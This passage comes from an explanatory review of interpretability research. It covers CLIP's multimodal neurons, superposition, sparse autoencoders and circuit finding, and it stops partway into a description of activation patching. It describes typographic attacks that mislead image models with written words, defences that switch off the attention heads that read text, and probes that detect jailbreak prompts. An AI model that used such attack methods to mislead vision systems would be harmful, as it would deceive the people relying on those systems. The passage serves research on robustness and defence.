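### Combining neurons into a class

To see how CLIP's neurons combine to identify an object, the team trained a sparse linear probe, a simple classifier that adds up a few weighted activations for each ImageNet label. It used only three neurons per label on average, so a person could read all of its weights. A hypothetical probe of this kind might contain:

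piggy bank = 2 × finance + 1 × toys

poodle = 2 × dog + 1 × curly hair

A photograph of a poodle might produce activations of 0.1 for finance, 0.2 for toys, 1.2 for dog and 0.8 for curly hair. The score for "poodle" is 2.4 + 0.8 = 3.2, and the score for "piggy bank" is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4.

In the real probe, the same few neurons supported groups of related labels. Bird neurons raised the scores for bald eagles, magpies and albatrosses, and a neuron for string instruments did the same for violins and banjos. These groups roughly match ImageNet's hierarchy of categories, although CLIP was not trained on that hierarchy.

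The probe reached a top-5 accuracy of 56.4 per cent, which is low for an image classifier, though remarkable for so few neurons. Studying the probe also explains only the probe's decisions, not those CLIP makes when a user supplies sentences. To explain those, the researchers simplified CLIP's last steps into a formula in which each image neuron has a weight that depends on the sentence. They call this approximation "somewhat extreme".

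The researchers used the formula to break down sentences such as "I feel jealous" into neurons. Jealousy came out as success plus grumpiness, and boredom as relaxation plus grumpiness. To test these results, they ran CLIP on a blank image, artificially raised the activation of the most important neuron for each emotion, and confirmed that the score for the matching word rose. This shows that the neuron can affect the score, but the sums are less reliable because the researchers had removed by hand some neurons that responded to pairs of letters.

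### Fooling CLIP with written words

If a neuron responds to both a word and an object, writing the word on a different object might change the label the model gives that object. Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, suggested testing this after the team discovered that the model was using text to classify images. The team calls this technique a typographic attack.

OpenAI's example is neuron 1330, a finance neuron that responds to both piggy banks and the string "$$$". Adding that string to a photograph of a dog made CLIP label it a piggy bank. In the hypothetical probe, the dollar signs might raise the finance activation from 0.1 to 2. The score for "piggy bank" would then be 4 + 0.2 = 4.2, which exceeds the poodle's 3.2 even though the evidence for a poodle has not changed.

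Goh and colleagues measured how often such attacks work. They added a word at eight fixed positions to 1,000 ImageNet photographs and counted an attack as successful if the target label became the classifier's top prediction. Before the attacks, the classifier labelled 74.2 per cent of the photographs correctly.

| Text added | Target label | Pixels changed (%) | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 7.59 | 95.4 |
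| shark | great white shark | 8.33 | 62.2 |
| meow | Siamese cat | 8.44 | 46.5 |
| $$$ | piggy bank | 6.99 | 36.4 |

Each edited photograph differs from its original only in the added text, so the experiment shows that the text caused the label to change. It is weaker evidence about any particular neuron, because adding text changes many activations at once. A more direct test would keep the text, reset the finance neuron to its activation on the original photograph and check whether the label "dog" returned.

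The team's predictions provide some support for the neuron-based account. The researchers found the attacks for piggy banks, waste containers and Siamese cats by looking for neurons that responded to particular text. "Meow" is not a label name, so someone who only tried label names would have missed it. But the researchers found the shark attack by trying label names, without examining neurons, and it worked more often than the attack based on the finance neuron.

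The attacks also reveal a drawback of using multimodal neurons as explanations. A neuron that responds to a concept in any form cannot by itself show which form was present. For example, explaining the label "piggy bank" by the finance neuron's high activation would be truthful, but it would omit the most important fact, that the neuron was responding to writing and there was no piggy bank in the picture.

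### Neurons with harmful associations

Some CLIP neurons link concepts in ways that could harm people. OpenAI lists a "Middle East" neuron (1895) associated with terrorism, an "immigration" neuron (395) that responds to Latin America, and a neuron (1257) that responds to both dark-skinned people and gorillas. Goh and colleagues also describe a neuron that responds to images of words such as "terrorism" and "attack" as well as "Islam" and "Muslim".

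They checked that last association using the activations of the whole layer rather than a single neuron. They ran pictures of words through the image encoder, subtracted the average activations for 10,000 English words, and compared the results. Apart from words containing "terror", the closest word to "terrorist" was "Muslims", with a cosine similarity of 0.52.

These findings show that the associations exist inside the image encoder, but not that an association affected a particular decision. If a company used CLIP to screen photographs, a person it rejected would also need to know whether neuron 395 was active for her photograph and whether this lowered her score. Even a neuron for a sensitive subject may have a harmless use. Goh and colleagues suggest, for example, that a neuron for hate speech could help CLIP match a hateful image with a caption that condemns it.

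The analysis of emotion words comes closer to showing an effect, because it connects neurons to the scores of sentences. A neuron for LGBT symbols contributed to "accepted", one for overweight people to "confident", and one for Asian culture to "pressured". If someone used CLIP to judge whether job applicants looked confident, the link between the neuron for overweight people and "confident" would be a reason to test whether body weight changed the scores. The test could compare photographs that differ only in the person's weight, without anyone having to interpret a neuron.

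OpenAI expects such associations to persist when developers adapt CLIP to new tasks, and thinks interpretability tools could help people find them in advance. That seems realistic, since a search through neurons can suggest biases to look for. But finding none would not rule out bias, because CLIP also represents many things without a dedicated neuron.

### The missing San Francisco neuron

When OpenAI researchers ran their own photographs through CLIP, it could often recognise that a picture came from San Francisco, and sometimes even the neighbourhood. They searched for a San Francisco neuron but could not find one. Attribution did not break the city down into meaningful parts such as "California" and "city" either.

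The evidence for this ability in CLIP is an anecdote, although CLIP's developers had separately shown that the model could locate photographs precisely. The researchers think the information is present in the activations, perhaps as a direction combining many neurons or in some more complicated form. A list of active neurons could therefore be accurate and still leave out the basis for a decision. If a system used the background of a photograph to infer where an applicant lived, an auditor looking for a neuron that represents the neighbourhood might not find one.

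### Effects that ablation hides

Later work on CLIP suggested that single neurons are less straightforward than they had seemed. Gandelsman and colleagues studied a version whose image encoder is a vision transformer. The encoder divides a picture into patches and processes each as a token, along with an extra class token whose final values become the list of numbers that represents the image.

The neurons in its MLP layers have almost no direct effect on that list. Ablating one of them also reveals little, because many neurons encode the same concept and later layers can compensate for the loss, which researchers call self-repair. Gandelsman and colleagues therefore measured what they call the second-order effect, the part of a neuron's contribution that passes through later attention heads and then straight to the output:

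effect = sum over later heads and positions of (activation × attention weight) × (fixed direction)

The direction depends on the neuron and the attention head but not on the image. If a neuron's activation is 2 at one patch and a later head gives that patch an attention weight of 0.3, the corresponding term is 0.6 times the direction.

The researchers then intervened on all the neurons in layer 9 at once. Replacing the neurons' activations with their averages left the model with an ImageNet accuracy of 52.3 per cent, while replacing only their second-order effects with averages reduced it to 29.6 per cent. The narrower intervention did more damage because the rest of the network could not compensate. So a neuron may still have played a part in a decision even if ablating it produces no visible change.

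Each neuron's second-order effect mattered for fewer than 2 per cent of images. That effect pointed in roughly the same direction each time, and because CLIP represents images and text in the same space, a program could describe the direction in words. The descriptions often mixed several concepts, as with neuron 2914, which matched "yacht", "motorhome" and a stretch limousine.

Gandelsman and colleagues used these mixtures to predict CLIP's mistakes. To make CLIP confuse dogs with deer, they found words that shared neurons with "deer" and had an image generator add the things those words named to pictures of dogs. About 23% of the pictures fooled CLIP, compared with under 1% when they chose the neurons at random. For four other pairs of categories, 5% to 8% of pictures fooled CLIP, compared with about 1% at most for neurons chosen at random. The descriptions therefore contain information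 about CLIP's behaviour, but they predict only a small share of its answers.

### Neurons that turn pictures into words

CLIP was trained on images and text together. In *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) looked for multimodal neurons in a system that joined BEIT, an image encoder trained without text, to GPT-J, a language model trained without images. A single linear layer, trained on captioned images, converted BEIT's output into inputs for GPT-J, whose weights stayed fixed.

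The researchers first checked whether this linear layer was translating pictures into words. The vocabulary tokens closest to each converted input matched the pictures no better than tokens chosen using random vectors, so the translation seemed to happen inside GPT-J.

To find the neurons responsible, they took the first noun in each generated caption and multiplied every neuron's activation by the gradient of that noun's score. They then examined each high-scoring neuron's output weights to see which words it made more likely. Unit 2019 in layer 14 responded to the parts of pictures that showed horses and promoted words such as "horses", "racing" and "ponies".

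Only half of the high-scoring neurons passed a readability test, which required at least seven of their top ten tokens to be English words of three or more letters. One unit in layer 9 was among the top 20 for several photographs, but its tokens included "lihood" and "Advertisements". An explanation that listed only the readable neurons would leave out some of the highest-scoring ones.

Ablation confirmed that the high-scoring neurons mattered as a group. Removing up to 6,400 of them lowered the noun's probability by 80 per cent on average and could make the concept disappear from the caption. Removing the same number of random neurons from the same layers made little difference. The 6,400 neurons were only 1.4 per cent of GPT-J's total of about 459,000 MLP neurons, but still far too many for a person to consider one by one. Schwettmann and colleagues also note that they studied only one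 system.

They use "multimodal" differently from Goh and colleagues. Their neurons respond to pictures and promote words, whereas CLIP's respond to the same concept in pictures and in writing. Whether a language model uses the same neurons when a person types "horse" is a separate question.

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct When Paired, Wrong When Split*, found very little sharing of that kind. They asked the vision-language model InstructBLIP for the same facts, either naming the subject in text alone or showing a picture and referring to "the person in the image". For each prompt, they ranked the neurons in InstructBLIP's language model by their contribution to the answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between the top 50 neurons for text and for images was 0.018, and for the top 1,000 it was 0.022. When a prompt included both a picture and the name, the top neurons were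 almost the same as for the picture alone, with an overlap of about 0.93.

Researchers can correct a fact in a model by changing a few weights, but because of this separation, corrections made using pictures often failed when a user asked about the same subject in text. Fu and colleagues had more success when they edited the two groups of neurons separately. The failed corrections are important evidence of the separation, because low overlap between ranked lists could also arise if shared neurons existed but ranked slightly too low to count. *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons* (2026), which looks for shared neurons in models that process sound, also distinguishes measuring overlap from testing whether a model relies on the neurons.

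Researchers have also started to test more explicitly whether a unit is multimodal. *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (2026) applies such a test to features from sparse autoencoders. An outside model separately describes the image patches and the text that activate a feature. The method then classifies the feature by how closely the two descriptions agree. It uses CLIP and a similar model to measure that agreement, so the result depends partly on those models' associations.

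### Typographic attacks on later models

In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) tested typographic attacks on a much wider range of models. They took 1,162 photographs, each showing an everyday object beside a note with an unrelated handwritten word. They also made a copy of each photograph with the writing covered. Models had to choose between the object's name and the written word, so guessing would be right half the time.

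Across 99 models of CLIP's general type, the writing reduced accuracy by 26 percentage points on average. The results for several models show how widely the effect varied:

| Model | Accuracy without the word (%) | Accuracy with the word (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP RN50 | 97.8 | 36.6 |
| CLIP ViT-L-14-336 | 99.2 | 33.9 |
| LLaVA 7B (v1.6) | 97.5 | 58.4 |
| LLaVA 34B (v1.6) | 99.0 | 84.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.1 | 52.0 |
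| Gemma 3 27B | 97.4 | 81.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3 | 91.1 |
| GPT-4o | 99.5 | 96.8 |

Both CLIP models scored below 50 per cent, so they chose the written word more often than the object. The LLaVA models use the second CLIP model as their image encoder, but the larger LLaVA model resisted the attack far better. The encoder's output must therefore still contain information about the object, which a stronger language model can use. Size doesn't fully explain the difference, since Gemma 3 12B did worse than the 4B version. Training data also matters, as one CLIP design scored from 68 to 92 per cent with the word present, depending on the dataset.

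GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 date from 2024 and 2025, and more capable models have since replaced them. Even these older models mostly resisted being misled by writing in a picture, so the behaviour of CLIP's neurons in 2021 is a poor guide to how current systems respond to it.

### Switching off the heads that read text

To find where text enters CLIP's representation of an image, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (*Dyslexify*, 2025) trained probes on the class token at each layer of several CLIP vision transformers. The probes got gradually better at identifying the object from layer to layer, but they could identify the written word only after a sharp improvement in the second half of the network. This improvement came after a few attention heads that focused on the parts of the image containing text.

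To test whether these heads mattered, the researchers changed where the heads attended. Shifting attention from the picture to the class token made attacks less effective, and shifting it back made them more effective. The 2021 experiments lacked this kind of internal intervention, which changes only the suspected component and keeps the photograph and its writing the same. It locates the effect in attention heads, though, and provides little evidence about individual neurons such as the one for finance.

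Hufe and colleagues used the finding to defend models against misleading words in photographs. Their program ranks the heads by how much attention they give to text and switches them off one at a time. It keeps each change that improves accuracy on photographs with misleading words, and stops before accuracy on ordinary photographs falls by one percentage point. The resulting circuits contained at most 10.1 per cent of a model's heads. Switching them off improved accuracy on photographs with misleading words by up to 31 percentage points, depending on the model and dataset.

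Hufe and colleagues also tested a model that classifies skin lesions. Adding misleading words to the images lowered its accuracy in detecting melanoma by up to 22 points, and the defence recovered up to 19. A hospital could use a circuit in this way without explaining any individual diagnosis. However, the defence removes much of the model's ability to read, and the team did not test attacks designed to get around it.

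Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, looked for the same kind of heads without labelled images. They broke down each head's output into sparse features and collected the images that activated each feature. Images that activate an object-tracking feature resemble one another, while those that activate a text-tracking feature may have little in common except similar writing. The team therefore switched off heads whose features were activated by unusually dissimilar images. An adaptive version switches off a head only when its output is unusually large compared with its output for images without text.

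They compared these methods with Dyslexify and with Defense-Prefix, which adds a learned token to the text prompts. The table gives average accuracy over five CLIP models, with two sets of photographs containing misleading words:

| Method | Ordinary photographs (%) | RTA-100, with words (%) | Disentangling, with words (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 81.5 | 55.1 | 45.6 |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4 | 63.6 | 67.8 |
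| Dyslexify | 81.3 | 66.1 | 63.7 |
| Dissimilar images | 80.5 | 69.9 | 82.4 |
| Dissimilar images, adaptive | 81.4 | 67.7 | 76.8 |

The adaptive version loses almost no accuracy on ordinary photographs, but it provides less protection. None of the methods raises accuracy on RTA-100 to the level reached on ordinary photographs, although the two sets contain different objects and so are not strictly comparable.

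Another study by the same group, *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026), suggests that the boundary of such a circuit is partly a matter of choice. Liu, Ye and colleagues varied the threshold for counting a head as one that reads text. In one CLIP model, a loose threshold selected 24 heads and a stricter one selected 15, yet accuracy under attack was similar (75.9 and 76.3 per cent). The strictest threshold selected only four heads, and accuracy fell to 66.5 per cent.

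The same study applied the method to the image encoders of newer vision-language models, including versions of Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Gemma 3. Their accuracy on questions about misleading pictures rose by between 0.01 and 1.73 percentage points, compared with gains of 12 to 23 points for CLIP models on RTA-100. The newer models often have no class token and pass information from every patch to the language model, so text in an image can affect the answer through many more paths.

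## Neurons with several meanings and the search for better units

Nearly a fifth of the neurons in the 2021 sample from CLIP responded to several unrelated things. InceptionV1 has such polysemantic neurons too. The best known, neuron 55 in layer mixed4e, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Its feature visualizations show a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. Olah and colleagues therefore concluded that the neuron responds to each of them separately, rather than to some less obvious property they share, such as a pair of round shapes side by side.

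Polysemantic neurons make circuits hard to read. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, the weight between them covers 25 connections between meanings, and researchers cannot consider these one at a time. Suppose a positive weight connects the cat-and-car neuron to a later neuron that responds to both sofas and traffic lights. The weight might help the network because cats sit on sofas, or because cars stop at traffic lights. It also makes a cat count as evidence of a traffic light, which may be a side effect that other weights cancel out. Researchers cannot tell from the weight alone which of these connections matters.

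### A car detector spread over dog detectors

One circuit in InceptionV1 suggests why neurons with several meanings form. A neuron in the layer mixed4c detects cars by responding to windows at the top of its patch and wheels at the bottom. The next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs, rather than keeping a dedicated car detector. The network had already separated cars from dogs before mixing them, so the mixture is not just a failure to tell them apart.

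Olah and colleagues think that this kind of superposition frees neurons for more important tasks. As long as dogs and cars do not appear together, a later layer can still compute which one was present.

### Three features in two neurons

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied the effect in very small networks. Each network squeezes a list of features into a smaller number of neurons and then tries to recover the list:

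h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The vector x lists the strength of each feature, h lists the activations of the neurons, and x′ is the recovered version of x. Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature. Multiplying h by Wᵀ measures how far h points along each direction, and b is a bias.

Three features fit into two neurons if their directions have length 1 and are 120 degrees apart:

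w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Multiplying any two of these directions entry by entry and adding the products gives about −0.5, so each active feature lowers the readings of the other two by half its strength. With a bias of zero, the results are:

| Active features | Readings before ReLU | Readings after ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Features 1 and 2 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
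| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, ReLU removes the negative readings and the feature is recovered exactly. When two are active, each is recovered at half its true strength. When all three are active, they cancel out, giving the same result as an input with no active features. Both neurons are polysemantic, since the first responds to all three features and the second to features 2 and 3.

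Superposition therefore works well only if features are sparse, meaning rarely active. If each of the three features is independently active in 1 per cent of inputs, then only about 1 per cent of the inputs with any active feature have more than one. If each is active in half of inputs, the proportion is 57 per cent.

Elhage and colleagues found that trained networks behave this way. They trained networks with two neurons to store five features of differing importance. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Networks without ReLU never stored more features than they had neurons.

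The researchers chose the features themselves in these experiments, and they thought it very unclear how far the results would generalize to real networks. But large layers have much more room for superposition, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of neurons. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes the situation as a chain, where ≪ means "far fewer than":

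active features ≪ neurons ≪ features ≪ patterns of active features

For example, 1,000 features of which at most three are active at once can form about 167 million patterns.

### Sparse autoencoders

If a layer stores features this way, researchers need to find the directions that stand for them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) searches for these directions by rewriting the layer's activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard form:

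z = ReLU(Wₑx + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d z + b_d

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Here x is the layer's activations, z holds the strength of each dictionary feature, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. Each column of W_d is one feature's direction in the layer. The first part of the loss is the squared reconstruction error. The second adds up the strengths in z and multiplies the total by λ, so a larger λ leaves fewer features active but makes the reconstruction worse. Some newer designs, such as TopK, keep a fixed number of the largest strengths and set the others to zero.

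Korznikov and colleagues trained dictionaries of 73,728 features to represent the 2,304 activation values in one layer of the language model Gemma 2 2B. Between 80 and 320 features were active at a time, depending on the setting.

The features often look specific. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes one feature in the small model Pythia 160M for percentage signs after numbers, one for adverbs of frequency such as "often", and one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. In early work on other small models, researchers found features for DNA sequences and legal terminology, and researchers then applied the method to GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. Some hoped the method would eventually list every feature in a model, which might let them check, for instance, that the model would never lie.

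### Good reconstructions from the wrong features

An SAE's reconstruction is never exact. Researchers usually report explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures. Korznikov and colleagues report 0.85 for a fully trained SAE on Gemma, so the reconstruction missed 15 per cent of the variation. An explanation built from the dictionary has to leave that part out or include it as an error term that nobody can interpret.

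A good reconstruction also does not show that the features are right. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on artificial data whose true features they knew. They built the data from 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others. Four SAE designs each reached an explained variance of about 0.71. Three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, almost all common ones, while TopK recovered 43 per cent. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent, but a related design, BatchTopK, recovered only three of the 3,200.

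The same team then trained SAEs on Gemma with some parts fixed at random values or held close to them. These versions scored almost as well as ordinary SAEs on automated interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on a test of editing the model's knowledge (0.73 against 0.72). In one version, each feature's direction could turn by up to 37 degrees from its random starting point, which leaves considerable room for learning. High scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence that the features are the model's own, although the results do not rule out that ordinary SAEs learn something. Other researchers have obtained plausible descriptions even from SAEs trained on networks with random weights.

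### Features that split or absorb one another

As a dictionary grows, one feature may split into several narrower ones. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found an SAE with one feature for tokens starting with "L" and another for tokens starting with "l". This split does little harm, since a reader can recognise both features.

Absorption is harder to notice. Feature 6510, in the same family of SAEs, seemed to detect tokens that start with "S", but it did not activate on "short". A feature for the word "short", number 1085, activated instead. Its direction was only about a fifth as close to the "starts with S" direction as feature 6510's, but it activated about five times as strongly, so it supplied a similar amount of information about the first letter. Ablating feature 1085 greatly reduced the model's ability to name the first letter of "short", but it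 had no significant effect after the researchers removed the "starts with S" part of the feature's direction.

Training favors absorption because it lowers the sparsity penalty. Suppose that "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions of length 1, and that both features are active with strength 1. The penalty is 2λ. Since "short" always starts with "S", the SAE can replace the "short" direction with one that combines both. A combined direction of length 1 needs a strength of √2 to give the same reconstruction, so the penalty falls to about 1.41λ. Chanin and colleagues proved that absorption lowers the loss in their simplified setting, and found it in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds released by others.

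Absorption could easily mislead an auditor. A feature labelled "mentions ethnicity" might stay inactive on the very word that affected a decision, because a narrower feature for that word had absorbed the broader one.

Leask and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, showed in two ways that no single SAE dictionary gives a final set of units. Adding features from a larger SAE to a smaller one sometimes improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete. Training a second SAE on the directions of the first often split the first SAE's features into simpler parts, so many of those features were not basic units.

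### Different dictionaries from the same data

Training an SAE starts from random weights, which are set by a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in the seed. They counted a feature as shared if its closest match in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, both for the weights that detect the feature and for its direction. The pairs shared 42 per cent of their features in Pythia 160M, but only 30 per cent in the larger Llama 3 8B, where each SAE had 131,000 features. Even when they compared nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the others. Many of these had good descriptions, so a feature that is easy to describe may still not appear in another training run.

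Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more reassuring results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, and on average a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs. Their test was more lenient because it compared only directions, and their dictionaries were smaller. Most features reappeared in nearly every run, while a smaller group almost never did. Removing these unstable features barely affected the reconstruction or GPT-2's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them as of the stable ones. The unstable features tended to respond to details of spelling and punctuation.

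Together, the unstable features still covered much the same region of the layer's activations in each run, so they were not pure noise. In the same way, two people can describe every position on a map, one using north and east and the other using north-east and north-west. Gerasimov and colleagues also built more stable dictionaries by pooling several runs and keeping the features that recurred most often, with little loss of explained variance.

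A second expert who trained a new SAE could therefore confirm many, but not all, of the first expert's features. If the first expert shared the original dictionary, the second could repeat the calculation, but this would not show that the dictionary was the right one.

### Do people find dictionary features clearer?

*Network Dissection* had found that AlexNet's neurons matched human concepts better than random mixtures of them did, but learned directions might still do better than neurons. *Local vs distributed representations* (2024) compared the two in experiments with 560 participants, who gave 15,720 responses. For each of 80 neurons in the image network ResNet-50, the researchers took the 300 images that activated it most. They used non-negative matrix factorization, rather than an SAE, to find directions in the layer that described those images, and kept the one that was most often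 the strongest. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a neuron or a direction and had to pick another image that belonged with them.

People did better with directions than with neurons in all three experiments, and the advantage grew in deeper layers. In the first experiment, people could sometimes pick the right image by category alone, for instance by realizing that the feature had nothing to do with monkeys. The second experiment made this harder, and people still did better with directions. Removing a direction also usually lowered the network's score for the label more than removing a neuron did. This may be partly because a direction draws on many neurons, so removing it takes away more of the layer's activity. The researchers call their task a loose proxy for interpretability, since people can group similar images without understanding what the network responds to.

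### Google DeepMind changes course

Clearer features should also be useful for practical tasks. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and Engels (2025) trained probes on SAE features in difficult conditions, where they expected the features to help. The SAE probes did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of simpler methods did not consistently improve results. In a post about the project, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they recall that promising early results kept disappearing once they found a strong enough method to compare them with.

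In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was giving basic SAE research lower priority. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues had tried to detect harmful requests to a version of Gemma 2 9B. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others, including unfamiliar jailbreaks (wording designed to get past a model's refusals). Some test prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

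A linear probe, which could use all the layer's activations, was nearly perfect even on unfamiliar kinds of prompt. A probe that used one SAE feature could not fit the training data. One that used about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of prompt but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The team also cited broader problems. Other groups had reported negative results when using SAEs to steer models or make them forget information, faults such as absorption kept appearing, and the few successes mostly involved narrow or contrived tasks. Smith and colleagues had found some use for SAEs, since the SAE probes helped them notice and correct a formatting difference between the harmful and harmless prompts in their training data. But they no longer expected SAEs to transform the field, and thought it had probably invested too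 much in them.

The interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that the experiment did not test what SAEs are supposed to do. He argued that even a perfect dictionary might not give better probes, because a classifier that relies on a few understandable concepts won't necessarily generalize better. He also said that a linear probe used only as a classifier explains nothing, so its success is evidence against the need for interpretability in general, not against SAEs in particular. Another commenter suggested that the model's own concept might differ slightly from the human label "harmful", so a fairer test would be to predict the model's behaviour, such as whether it was about to refuse.

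A member of the DeepMind team replied that the decision rested on all the evidence together, and that such a large gap still suggested the SAEs had missed the right concepts. One of the team's results supports this reply. Ordinary linear probes also did worse on unfamiliar prompts when trained on the SAE's reconstruction. Marks's objection does not explain this result, because those probes did not have to rely on a few features. The reconstruction had apparently lost information about harmful intent.

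Marks saw more promise in using human judgement to remove unwanted features. He and his colleagues had earlier used SAE features to stop a classifier of biographies from relying on gender, without data that separated gender from occupation. Simply deleting gendered words later turned out to work well on the same task. Marks accepted that this made the result less impressive, but argued that the approach could help where no such shortcut exists.

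### Training models with few connections

SAEs try to separate a network's mixed features after training. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, instead trained language models whose features were less mixed from the start. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections through which to mix features.

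The OpenAI team trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks. For each task, the team used a pruning program to search for the smallest circuit that still performed well when every other unit was held at its average activation. At the same level of performance, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models. Removing only the circuit from a model severely damaged performance on its task.

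One circuit uses 12 units and nine connections to close quoted text with the matching kind of quotation mark. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where the model predicts the closing mark.

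Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages the output of an open-bracket detector over the preceding text, and a high enough average indicates a list inside a list. If the detector outputs 1 for each open bracket and 0 for anything else, two open brackets give an average of 0.2 over ten tokens but only 0.05 over 40. Gao and colleagues predicted from this circuit that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. Olah and colleagues had called for falsifiable predictions of this kind in 2020.

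The main drawback is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and the team thinks they are unlikely ever to match the most capable systems. Some concepts are still spread over several units, especially in harder tasks. The team also trained sparse models alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. Changing the quotation-mark unit in the sparse model and translating that change to the dense model made the dense model much more likely to choose the other mark. The team describes these results as preliminary.

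### Back to the neurons

Other researchers questioned whether neurons in ordinary language models are as unsuitable as units of explanation as many had assumed. Elhage and colleagues had described two opposing pressures. Superposition spreads features over many neurons, but a nonlinearity such as ReLU encourages features to line up with single neurons because it acts on each neuron separately. Researchers cannot tell from theory alone which pressure is stronger in a given model.

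Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier comparisons put neurons at a disadvantage by using the outputs of an MLP layer, which are weighted sums of its neurons' activations. The nonlinearity does not act on these sums, so features have no particular reason to line up with them. Using the activations themselves made circuits about 100 times smaller. Replacing integrated gradients with RelP, the attribution method based on relevance propagation, closed the remaining gap with SAEs.

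The main test was whether Llama 3.1 8B would continue "The parents" with "are" or "is". Setting all but about 200 of the neurons in its MLP layers to their average activations left the model's preference almost unchanged. Setting only those 200 to their averages removed nearly all of the preference. Using neurons also avoids the reconstruction error of an SAE, and there is no dictionary to train or seed to choose.

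Arora and colleagues also traced how the model answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", a question Anthropic researchers had studied using attribution graphs. They found 257 influential neurons and sorted 23 that had meaningful descriptions into six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state. Changing five of the six groups altered the model's top answer, but changing the "state" group did not. For most of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital.

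These results show that few neurons matter to a given answer, but not that each neuron has one meaning. One neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, according to its automatic description, and one in the "say Austin" group responds to words ending in "un". The researchers named the groups after choosing neurons whose descriptions made sense, and left more than 200 others out of the diagram. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

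### Dividing up the weights

Researchers can also look for meaning in the weights instead of the activations. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tested whether weights can be explained individually. In sparse models, a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights could be, far more than in dense models. In a dense model, the same weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each.

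Researchers are trying to split the trained weights of dense models into simpler components. Gao and colleagues cite two such methods, attribution-based parameter decomposition and stochastic parameter decomposition. Both write a network's weights as a sum of simple parts and aim to make only a few of those parts responsible for any one output. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) also decomposes the weights to extract circuits. According to the study of individual weights, the field has yet to identify an interpretable way to divide up a dense model's weights.

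## Finding circuits in language models

In an image network such as InceptionV1, researchers could read a circuit largely from the weights. This is harder in transformers because how much an attention head takes from each token depends on the text, so the same weights connect different words in different sentences. Every layer also takes input from the residual stream, so a component in the first layer can directly affect components in any later layer.

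For this reason, researchers find most connections by intervening on the model while it runs, and use the weights as a further check. The idea of a circuit has stayed much the same. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines it as a subgraph (some of the network's nodes and the edges connecting them) that performs a given task. In a language model, the nodes may be attention heads, whole MLP layers, single neurons or learned features, such as those from a sparse autoencoder. A model has far fewer heads than neurons, so heads are easier to test one at a time, but a single head can play many unrelated roles.

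### Activation patching

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another to see whether it carries an effect. Suppose a model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". A convenient score is the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John". The test takes three runs:

1. A researcher runs the model on this clean prompt and saves the activations. The score is 3, so the model favours "Mary".
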